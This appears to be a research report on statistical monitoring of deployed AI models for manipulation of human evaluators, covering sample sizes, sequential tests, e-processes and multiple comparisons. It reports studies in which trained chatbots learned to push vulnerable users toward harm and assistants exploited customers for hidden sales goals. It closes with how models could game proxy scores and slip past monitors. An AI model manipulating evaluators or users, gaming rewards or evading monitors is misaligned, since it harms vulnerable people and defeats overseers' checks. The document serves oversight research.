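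Human ratings of AI systems and online content confirm that ignoring which ratings came from the same person makes results look too certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled real ratings to simulate comparing two models, one of which they had deliberately made worse. In one dataset, of social media comments, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to show a difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch together, the comparison needed 2,500. The researchers tried only a few fixed numbers of ratings, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about two to ten. Both totals are also small because the simulated difference was large, with 30% of the worse model's responses altered at random.

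Test questions have the same problem when several concern one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it in tests of Anthropic's models. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error on one reading test 3.05 times as large, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions.

A developer can estimate the effect in its own records by resampling whole evaluators instead of single ratings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI models, does the same with groups of related test items. Resampling evaluators requires a stable identifier for each one, which Pandita and colleagues say evaluation data usually lack.

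### Reusing evaluators and items

If each evaluator judges both versions of the model, her leniency affects both approval rates equally and cancels out. Suppose each one judges 100 old outputs and 100 new ones in random order. If the new version shifts everyone's approval by the same amount, about 310 evaluators are enough to detect a one-point change. If some people are more susceptible than others, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of five points, it takes about 510. If a separate group judged each version, it would take about 4,000 evaluators in all.

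However, this design detects only influence that affects ratings of the new outputs more than ratings of the old ones. If working with the new version makes evaluators more generous overall, they will also approve more old outputs, and the comparison will cancel out that effect. To detect a general change, the developer has to compare evaluators who have worked with the new version to different evaluators who haven't, and the full design effect applies to that comparison.

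Having exposed and unexposed evaluators judge the same outputs saves data in a similar way. Neither group can then happen to get better outputs, and the developer can subtract one verdict from the other for each output. Miller recommends this for comparing AI models on the same test questions. If the two verdicts on an output have a correlation of *r*, the number of outputs needed falls to (1 − *r*) times the original. A correlation of 0.25 would reduce 33,000 to about 25,000, and 0.5 would halve it. Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5 reports a saving of only a third, but his formula gives a half. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to three or more models.

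The correlation is likely to be highest when the same person rates the same item twice, for instance in January and July. Items she is unlikely to remember give a fairer test, but they don't reduce the number of ratings needed by as much.

### When only a few people are affected

An effect on a small share of people is hard to detect in an overall average. If a model raises approval by 20 points among 2% of people and doesn't affect anyone else, overall approval rises by only 0.4 points. Detecting that rise takes about 206,000 independent ratings per group, while comparing only the affected people would take about 80. Averaging over everyone makes the effect 50 times smaller, and the number of ratings needed grows with the square of that factor, so it takes about 2,500 times as many.

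*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training could produce this kind of targeting. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, chat with simulated users. Another AI model rated each reply as the user would, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling or drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice. A few "gameable" users, described in a background note as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in.

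Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still advising the others appropriately. In a version with equal numbers of each type and no note about gullibility, it learned to use the only difference between them, which was whether they liked red or blue. In another, nothing in the starting information distinguished the two types, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

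These results show that training can find a small vulnerable group, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, and they say they aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. The harm was also blatant in this setting, so a reader who opened an affected conversation would have noticed it.

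A later test suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of different sizes in three environments adapted from the earlier study. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models exploited them more in the other two settings, where users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful (0.81) or asked political questions (0.72). Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist broke the link between size and exploitation. The users were again simulated, and half of them were gameable, so the study does not test whether the models would have found a group as small as 2%.

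Some evidence comes from a chatbot in public use, though it concerns flattery in general. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team concluded that its models for predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward, and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

Paid evaluators may be harder to target than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. The exception is an evaluator who talks to the model and reveals something about her views or mood. A model could still influence verdicts on a small share of topics without such information, and the effect would be diluted in the same way. Li's pooled monitor missed a fault in one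 topic because of this kind of dilution.

### Finding the affected group

When companies test changes to their websites, many visitors never reach the part that changed, which often dilutes the measured effect. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to estimate the effect among people who encounter the change and multiply it by their share of all users. This gives a more precise estimate of the overall effect, provided the change has no effect on anyone else. According to *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), affected users also tend to resemble one another more than the general population does, which reduces the noise further.

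A developer may have to run both versions of a system on the same input to find the cases where their outputs differ, which takes a lot of computation. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) reports that checking only a sample of cases reduced the standard error by 36% in a real test. Without this method, the test would have needed about two and a half times as much data to reach the same precision.

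For manipulation, it is hard to know which users to look at. The developer has to define the group by something the model could not have influenced, such as the topic or the user's first message, and apply the same definition to both versions. "People who liked a flattering reply" would not work, because that group partly consists of people the flattery worked on.

Searching many segments of evaluators is feasible. Suppose a developer divides its evaluators into 50 equal segments, one of which is the affected 2%. Testing each segment at a 5% risk of false alarm would produce two or three false alarms on average. Dividing that risk by 50 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but raises the requirement in each segment from about 80 ratings per group to about 180. The total across all segments is about 9,000 per group, far below 206,000. These are still independent ratings, so ideally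 each comes from a different person. The reduction disappears if the affected people are scattered across all the segments.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* how precise a comparison can be when researchers choose the groups themselves. They gave shopping and advice assistants a hidden sales goal, then sent them pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" versus "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two AI judges labelled whether each reply used the customer's situation to push the hidden goal.

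Across nine open models, the goal increased such replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls (confidence interval 8.3 to 12.4). The difference was 6.7 points for distressed customers and −3.4 points for customers who said they understood little about the subject. There was no effect for those with nobody to talk to. A monitor that checked only the last two groups would have found nothing wrong. The hidden goal came from an instruction, not from training on feedback, and the experiment measured what the assistants wrote rather than whether it changed anyone's mind.

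### A gap is noisier than its parts

Measuring an approval-outcome gap means subtracting one uncertain change from another. If the two changes are estimated from separate samples, their variances add.

The evaluators in the earlier example approved 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a one-point rise in accuracy should raise approval by half a point. If accuracy starts at 60%, detecting a one-point change in approval takes about 33,000 ratings before an update and another 33,000 after it. Detecting a one-point change in accuracy takes about 38,000 checked answers before and 38,000 after. Detecting a one-point gap between the actual change in approval and the change expected from accuracy takes about 42,000 ratings and 42,000 checked answers both before and after the update, even if the developer knows exactly how much approval should rise with accuracy.

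Crossed re-rating needs even more ratings because it compares two differences, which combines the noise from four approval rates. Detecting Pattern A's eight-point effect would take about 1,000 independent ratings in each of the four cells, and detecting a one-point effect would take 66,000 in each.

Outcome data is usually scarcer than approval ratings because it takes longer and costs more to collect, and extra ratings cannot make up for the shortage. If the developer has 1,000 checked answers and 33,000 ratings from before the update, and the same numbers from after it, the smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is 3.2 points. Ten times as many ratings would lower that only to 3.1 points.

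Collecting a verdict and an outcome for the same answers helps. A batch that happens to contain more correct answers raises both measures, and subtracting the expected approval removes that shared noise. In the example, about 24,000 answers with both would be enough to detect a one-point gap. This is fewer than approval alone requires, but each answer needs an expensive check.

The false approval rate avoids some dilution because it leaves out correct answers. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 wrong answers per group. If 40% of answers are wrong, the developer has to check about 3,800 answers to find that many. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, the developer has to check about 30,000. Improving the model therefore makes this kind of manipulation harder to detect, though it also leaves fewer bad outputs for evaluators to approve.

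### What a null result allows one to say

A test that finds no significant effect still gives an upper bound on the effect, but the bound may be too high to be reassuring. Suppose a developer compares 10,000 independent ratings of each version and finds that approval has risen by 0.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 1.6 points, so any rise was probably no more than 1.6 points. If 100 evaluators per group had each given 100 ratings, with ρ at 0.05, the upper limit would be 3.4 points.

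Neither result is useful for detecting an effect on a 2% minority. If the people in that minority already approve 70% of outputs, winning their approval every time would raise their rate by 30 points and the overall average by only 0.6 points, which is well within the confidence interval.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested AI coding models, reports a difference too small for its test to detect reliably. In one comparison, results differed by 27.6 percentage points when the instructions were reworded, but the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 34.9 points. The paper concludes that an effect of that size "can neither be shown nor ruled out". Its main experiment repeated each task 13 times, but having only 36 tasks limited its statistical power. Extra ratings from one evaluator add little for the same reason.

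Before seeing the data, a developer should state the smallest effect that would matter, as Aldahoul and colleagues did for political conversations. Otherwise, it is easy to pick a threshold that the result happens to meet.

A reviewer may find no cases of a rare event, such as a reply that invents evidence. The rule of three then gives an approximate upper limit on the event's rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 conversations with no cases, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a week in a service with a million weekly conversations. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 conversations with no cases.

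*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, including in subgroups of patients. The guarantee is much weaker for subgroups. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with a minority that accounts for 2% of conversations. That is too few for the approximation, but if none of the 20 shows the effect, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 14% for its rate in that group.

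The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers catch half the cases, the limit for 1,000 conversations doubles to 0.6%. Participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment flagged 4% of flattering turns. At that rate, the limit would be 7.5%.

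## How can monitoring run continuously without constant false alarms?

A developer monitoring a deployed model will want to check the ratings every day and act as soon as something seems wrong. But each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. They compared pupils with and without the app after every 10 pupils per group, testing at the usual 5% level and stopping at the first significant difference. False alarms had occurred in 19.5% of the trials after 10 tests and 37.6% after 100, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.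 The rate stayed this low because the tests shared most of their data. With 100 independent tests, there would have been at least one false alarm 99% of the time.

A developer that needs to check the data only a few times can schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each one. In an example from Patra and Jha, one check halfway through at a significance level of about 0.5% and a final one at about 4.8% keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. That rate is no longer guaranteed if somebody adds an unplanned check.

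### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets a developer check the results after every rating. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that evaluators still approve 70% of outputs or that they now approve 72%. After each rating, the developer updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the ratings so far would be at 72% than at 70%. The ratio is multiplied by 0.72/0.70 (about 1.029) for an approval and by 0.28/0.30 (about 0.933) for a rejection.

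The rule, which Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, states in logarithms, has two boundaries:

- If the ratio reaches the upper boundary, conclude that approval has risen.
- If it reaches the lower boundary, conclude that it hasn't.
- Otherwise, collect another rating.

Wald's approximate boundaries are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the risk of a false alarm and β is the risk of missing the shift. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21.

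The test takes about 2,000 ratings on average if approval has risen to 72%, and about 1,400 if it hasn't. An ordinary one-sided test with the same error rates would need about 3,200 every time. (All three figures are well below the 8,200 per group for an ordinary comparison of two versions, mainly because they treat the old rate of 70% as known exactly.)

### Cumulative sum charts

Wald's test ends when it reaches a conclusion, but a model that hasn't shifted its evaluators by March may still do so in June. A cumulative sum chart deals with this by never concluding that all is well. It adds up the logarithms of the same multipliers, so an approval adds 0.028 and a rejection subtracts 0.069, but the total can't fall below zero:

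new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + logarithm of the multiplier).

While approval stays at 70%, the total drifts down and keeps returning to zero. If approval rises to 72%, the total starts to climb, no matter how long approval had been at 70%.

If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4.6, the logarithm of 100, the chart detects a rise to 72% after about 3,800 ratings on average. Random runs of approvals will also set it off eventually, so its users report the average time to a false alarm, here about 100,000 ratings, instead of an overall false-alarm rate. A developer that collects 10,000 ratings a week would get a false alarm about every ten weeks. Raising the threshold to 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, lengthens that to about two years and delays detection by only about 2,400 ratings.

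False alarms arrive at roughly random times, so a monitor that averages one false alarm per 100,000 ratings still has about a 10% chance of raising one in the first 10,000.

### E-processes

An e-process, the kind of running evidence measure that Li used to monitor AI judges, can limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. It is easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each rating changes it:

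new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (observation − expected value)).

Here the observation is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and the expected value is 0.70. The bettor must choose the bet before seeing the rating and must keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative. With a bet of 0.095, an approval multiplies wealth by 1.029 and a rejection multiplies it by 0.933. These are Wald's multipliers, because the best bet on a rise to exactly 72% reproduces his likelihood ratio.

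If approval is still 70%, the bet is fair and the bettor's average wealth stays at 1. If she stops as soon as she has 100, her average is still at most 1, so her chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. Statisticians call a test with this guarantee anytime-valid.

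Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, give a simple approximation for how long a real change takes to show. It is the logarithm of 1/α divided by the growth rate, meaning the average increase in the logarithm of wealth per rating. If approval has risen to 72%, the growth rate is

0.72 × ln(0.72/0.70) + 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.30) ≈ 0.000965.

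The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 4,800 independent ratings on average. Half of runs would take fewer than about 3,900 ratings, but one in ten would take more than 8,700.

| Method | If approval rises to 72% | If approval stays at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test (α = 5%, β = 20%) | Decision after about 2,000 ratings, correct 80% of the time | Decision after about 1,400 ratings, wrong 5% of the time |
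| Cumulative sum chart, threshold 100 | Alarm after about 3,800 ratings | False alarm every 100,000 ratings on average |
| Cumulative sum chart, threshold 1,000 | Alarm after about 6,200 ratings | False alarm every million ratings on average |
| E-process, threshold 100 | Alarm after about 4,800 ratings | At most a 1% chance of a false alarm, ever |

The e-process does best in the table, but its figure of 4,800 ratings assumes that approval rose on the first day. A bettor who keeps making the same bet while approval stays at 70% gradually loses her money. After 10,000 ratings, she typically has less than a ten-thousandth of her stake left, and detecting a rise that began then would take about 15,000 more ratings. One remedy is to start a new e-process at every model update, when a change is most likely. With twelve updates a year and a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm during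 the year is at most 12%. Raising the threshold to 1,200 would lower that limit to 1%, but detection would then take about 7,300 ratings on average.

The developer also has to guess the size of the shift. A bet that is ideal for a two-point rise is twice as large as it should be for a one-point rise, and the bettor's wealth then barely grows. She can instead split her stake equally between two bets, one suited to each rise, since a mixture of fair bets is fair. Either half can then reach the combined target of 100 by growing 200-fold. Detecting a two-point rise takes at most about 5,500 ratings on average, and detecting a one-point rise at most about 22,000. Zhou, Xie and Liu do something similar, averaging the wealth over a continuous range of bets.

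### What anytime validity costs

Sequential tests need less data on average because they can stop early when the evidence is strong. But at any sample size fixed in advance, an anytime-valid test is less powerful than an ordinary test planned for that size. For example, an ordinary one-sided test at the 1% level has an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 72% after about 5,200 ratings. By then, the e-process would have reached 100 about two-thirds of the time.

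That comparison favors the e-process because it assumes the size of the shift is known. Patra and Jha simulated trials of a reading app without that assumption. When the app had a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while an ordinary test planned for that sample size had 52% power. By 400 pupils per group, the figures were 48% and 81%. The e-process reached 92% at 1,000. When the app had no effect, the e-process gave false alarms in only 2.2% of trials, although its guarantee allowed 5%. Part of the reason is that Ville's inequality covers monitoring that never ends, and these trials stopped at 1,000 pupils per group.

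This drawback seems worth accepting when monitoring is open-ended, but a developer that knows it will check only once, a month after release, should use an ordinary test.

### When the bet isn't fair

Ville's inequality holds only if the expected value is right for every rating, given all the ratings before it. Differences in leniency between evaluators break this condition. If the last 20 ratings came from someone who approves 80% of what they rate, the next rating's chance of approval probably isn't 70%.

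Suppose evaluators give 100 ratings each, one evaluator after another, and 5% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between evaluators, as in the earlier sample-size example. The chance that wealth ever reaches 100 when nothing has changed is then roughly 40%, rather than the 1% the developer thinks it has guaranteed.

With randomised pairs, the developer doesn't need to know the old approval rate exactly. Each evaluator judges one output from the old version and one from the new, in random order and without knowing which is which. The developer ignores pairs in which both outputs get the same verdict. If no evaluator treats the two versions differently, the new version should be the approved one in half of the remaining pairs on average, however lenient the evaluators are. But this method needs more data. If the approval rate rises from 70% to 72%, it takes about 9,500 pairs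 on average to give evidence of 100 to 1.

### Two hundred groups at once

Detecting manipulation that affects only a minority of evaluators or topics requires testing many groups separately. Even ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (Valentin, 2026, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*). Testing 200 groups at that level would produce about 10 false alarms per round, or 520 a year if the rounds are weekly.

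The strictest response is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests. The earlier search of 50 segments did this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 groups, the threshold for each group is 0.025%.

A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The developer ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 5%/200, the second with 2 × 5%/200, and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and flags that group and every group earlier in the ranking. Suppose the five smallest p-values are as follows, and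 the rest are far above their limits.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00075 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | No | No |

In another of Patra and Jha's simulations, the app improved 3 of 20 outcomes. Uncorrected tests found 2.4 of the 3 on average, but 58% of the simulated studies had at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction cut that share to 4% but found only 1.3 of the real effects on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 1.5, and 11% of studies had at least one false alarm.

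How strictly to limit false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If one alarm is enough to withdraw a model, a single false alarm would withdraw it without cause, so the developer should control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of any false alarm across all the tests. If an alarm only sends a sample of outputs to a reviewer, the developer can accept a few unnecessary reviews in order to find more of the affected groups.

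Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which may not hold when groups share evaluators and topics. A version for e-processes works under any kind of dependence, but with 200 groups and a 5% false discovery rate, it requires evidence of 4,000 to 1 to flag a single group. In Patra and Jha's simulation, this method found at most 0.6 of the 3 real effects.

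Under sequential monitoring, a much stricter threshold delays an alarm only moderately, because the time to an alarm grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Detecting a two-point rise takes about 3,100 ratings on average at a threshold of 20 and about 8,600 at a threshold of 4,000. A developer that monitors 200 groups at the higher threshold therefore needs less than three times as many ratings from the affected group as it would if it monitored that group alone at the lower threshold. However, the evaluators in a small group may take a long time to provide 8,600 ratings.

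### Why most alarms could still be false

Even a well-controlled test can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 model updates shift evaluators' approval in a way that better outcomes don't explain, leaving 990 without this problem.

| False-alarm rate per update | Power | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
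| 1% | 80% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.1%, with no extra ratings | 31% | 3 | 1 | 76% |

At the usual 5% significance level, six out of seven alarms are false. At 0.1%, most alarms are real, but keeping 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test takes a little over twice as many ratings. A developer that lowers the level without collecting more ratings will miss about seven in ten affected updates, as the last row shows.

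The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured what share of updates shift evaluators. If 10% did, 64% of alarms would be real even at the 5% level.

A real alarm here means only that an unexplained shift occurred. If one such shift in five came from manipulation, then even at the 0.1% level, fewer than one alarm in five would lead to a manipulative model. A monitor that tested raw approval would do much worse. Developers update models to improve them, so approval should rise after many updates, and the monitor would keep raising alarms about improvements.

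### Would monitoring have exposed Harold Shipman?

The murders committed by Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed patients for more than two decades, are a famous test case for this kind of monitoring. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and identified 45 probable ones. Most were older women whose deaths had seemed natural when considered individually.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a version of Wald's test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, comparing them with the number expected. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with. He was arrested in 1998, and only an alarm in 1985 would have come before most of the murders.

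The end of 1985 is a best-case date for detecting Shipman. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes him as only theoretically detectable then, because nobody had data on individual doctors' death rates. The analysts also knew whom they were looking for and which deaths to count.

The 2003 analysis looked at one family doctor, so it can't show how many innocent doctors the same test would have flagged. *Following Shipman* (2003), a pilot study at Imperial College London, gives the best available answer. It applied cumulative sum charts to 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. At a threshold designed to catch 97% of doctors whose death rates were high by two standard deviations, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. Poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably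 explained most of the other 32.

Spiegelhalter and Best report that a stricter setting flagged 12 doctors, again including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explains their figures. England and Wales had more than 27,000 family doctors, and Spiegelhalter and Best say nobody knows how many innocent ones would have been flagged nationally. If the pilot's rates held everywhere, the stricter setting would have flagged roughly 300 innocent doctors and the looser one roughly 850.

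These doctors' patients really did die more often than expected, so more data would not have cleared the doctors. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after the Imperial team adjusted for patients' ages, and the records contained little else about who was likely to die. The team widened its thresholds to allow for such unmeasured differences, but most of the alarms still had an innocent explanation. A group of evaluators that handles unusually persuasive but correct answers could likewise trigger alarms month after month without any manipulation.

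Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts are useful for screening, provided a cautious investigation follows each alarm. Experience in English hospitals supports this conclusion. Since 2007, a related system has sent them monthly alerts about 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by the group that runs the system, reports that it was critical in triggering the investigation that found severe failings at Stafford Hospital.

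### What recent AI monitors test

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. Every such test has a null hypothesis, a claim assumed to be true until there is strong enough evidence against it, and an alarm is evidence against only that claim.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor a model's output as the model produces it. A second AI model scores how likely the output is to be safe or correct, and an alarm sounds if the score ever falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples. With 999 safe examples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, for instance, they would choose the highest threshold that flags no more than 49 of them.

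They compare this with E-valuator, a 2025 method that turns the same scores into an e-process by estimating how the scores are distributed at each step. On maths problems, E-valuator caught more wrong solutions, but the simple threshold caught them earlier, after about half the solution. One version of E-valuator exceeded its permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on one of the two models tested. Its bets are fair only if the estimated distributions are accurate, which may be why the guarantee failed.

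Both methods define a false alarm as flagging a safe output, so their null hypothesis is in effect that the individual output is safe. This makes them poor at detecting small shifts across many outputs. At a 5% false alarm rate, they could also wrongly flag 50,000 conversations a week on a service with a million safe ones.

Adaptive auditing, the method of Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, comes closer to handling cases where only a small group is affected. An auditor chooses which kinds of input to test next based on the results so far. Because she commits to each bet before seeing the result, her evidence stays valid even though she is looking for failures. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy and she bets that accuracy on a certain kind of question is only 60%. Her wealth starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.10, or 4, and each right answer by 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Three wrong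 answers in a row raise it to 64, past the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. The researchers report that audits sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

The audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that every sufficiently large group of inputs meets the target, and rejecting it means the system has a weak spot. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will eventually settle on groups that miss the target. Rejecting it means the system has passed this audit, which is reassuring only if the auditor is good at finding weak spots.

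Zhou, Xie and Liu's method tests whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or about the same, within a stated tolerance. It uses an AI judge to choose which answers are most worth labeling by hand, and stops once the result is clear. A monitor that compares evaluators' approval with actual outcomes could use this method to measure the outcomes with fewer human labels.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
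|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues, and in effect E-valuator | This output is safe or correct | This output may be unsafe or wrong |
| Adaptive auditing, model's null | Every large enough group of inputs meets the target | Some group falls short |
| Adaptive auditing, auditor's null | The auditor's search will settle on groups that fall short | The system passed this audit |
| Zhou, Xie and Liu | For example, accuracy rose by no more than the tolerance | The update improved the model |

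None of these hypotheses is about manipulation, because a statistical test needs a claim about how often something happens. Manipulation depends on how an evaluator reached a judgment, so no e-process could distinguish an honest argument from a trick that changed approval by the same amount.

These methods also treat their labels as correct, so a model that has influenced the people who supply the labels may pass every test.

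A developer can test for manipulation more directly by monitoring the false approval rate. The null hypothesis is that evaluators approve wrong answers no more often than before, and the bettor wagers only on answers that independent experts have found to be wrong. If the rate rises from 40% to 45%, reaching 100 to 1 evidence against the null takes about 900 wrong answers on average, or about 2,200 checked answers if 40% are wrong. Subtler errors could also cause this rise, so the developer would still need to compare exposed and unexposed evaluators on the same wrong answers, then read the outputs to find the cause of any difference.

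## How could a model that adapts to monitoring shape the signals?

The sample sizes and alarm thresholds so far assume that a model influences its evaluators the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring. An adaptive model changes its behaviour in response to monitoring. Training can cause this by rewarding whatever passes the monitor, even if the model intends nothing and has no information about the monitor. A model can also reason about how someone will check its work and act on that reasoning.

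In other settings, researchers have trained models until a score no longer tracked quality, and have recorded models reasoning about tests and graders. But there seems to be no published case of a model adapting to statistical monitoring of human evaluators. The accounts below of how each signal could fail and how much influence could stay hidden are therefore theoretical.

### When the signal becomes a target

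Suppose a developer uses a monitor to check 100 candidate models for an approval-outcome gap. Ten of them manipulate evaluators, and the monitor flags eight of the ten. If the developer discards those eight, two of the remaining 92 models are manipulative. If the developer instead retrains the eight until the monitor stops flagging them, the retraining might remove the manipulation in four and only make it harder to measure in the other four. Six of the 100 models would then be manipulative, and the monitor would flag none of them, even though nobody asked for concealment and no model planned it.

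This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Using a signal to decide which models to release has the same effect as training on it, but the effect is usually weaker because choosing among a few candidates is a much smaller search than training.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model produces one of three answers, each of which has a proxy score that stands in for its quality.

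| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across ordinary answers, the score and true quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so a validation study would probably endorse the score. But suppose the developer generates several answers each time and keeps the one with the highest score:

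| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little searching replaces mediocre answers with good ones. More searching finds the trick, and quality collapses while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by keeping the best-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

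For the best-of-*n* method, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*).

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws erode that gain. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

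Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. They used an AI model in place of human labellers and left a test with human preferences to future work.

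The rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters most. In the three-answer example, the damage came from an answer the model gave only 2% of the time. A developer who validates a monitor on typical outputs therefore learns little about how it will perform on the outputs the model learns to produce in training.

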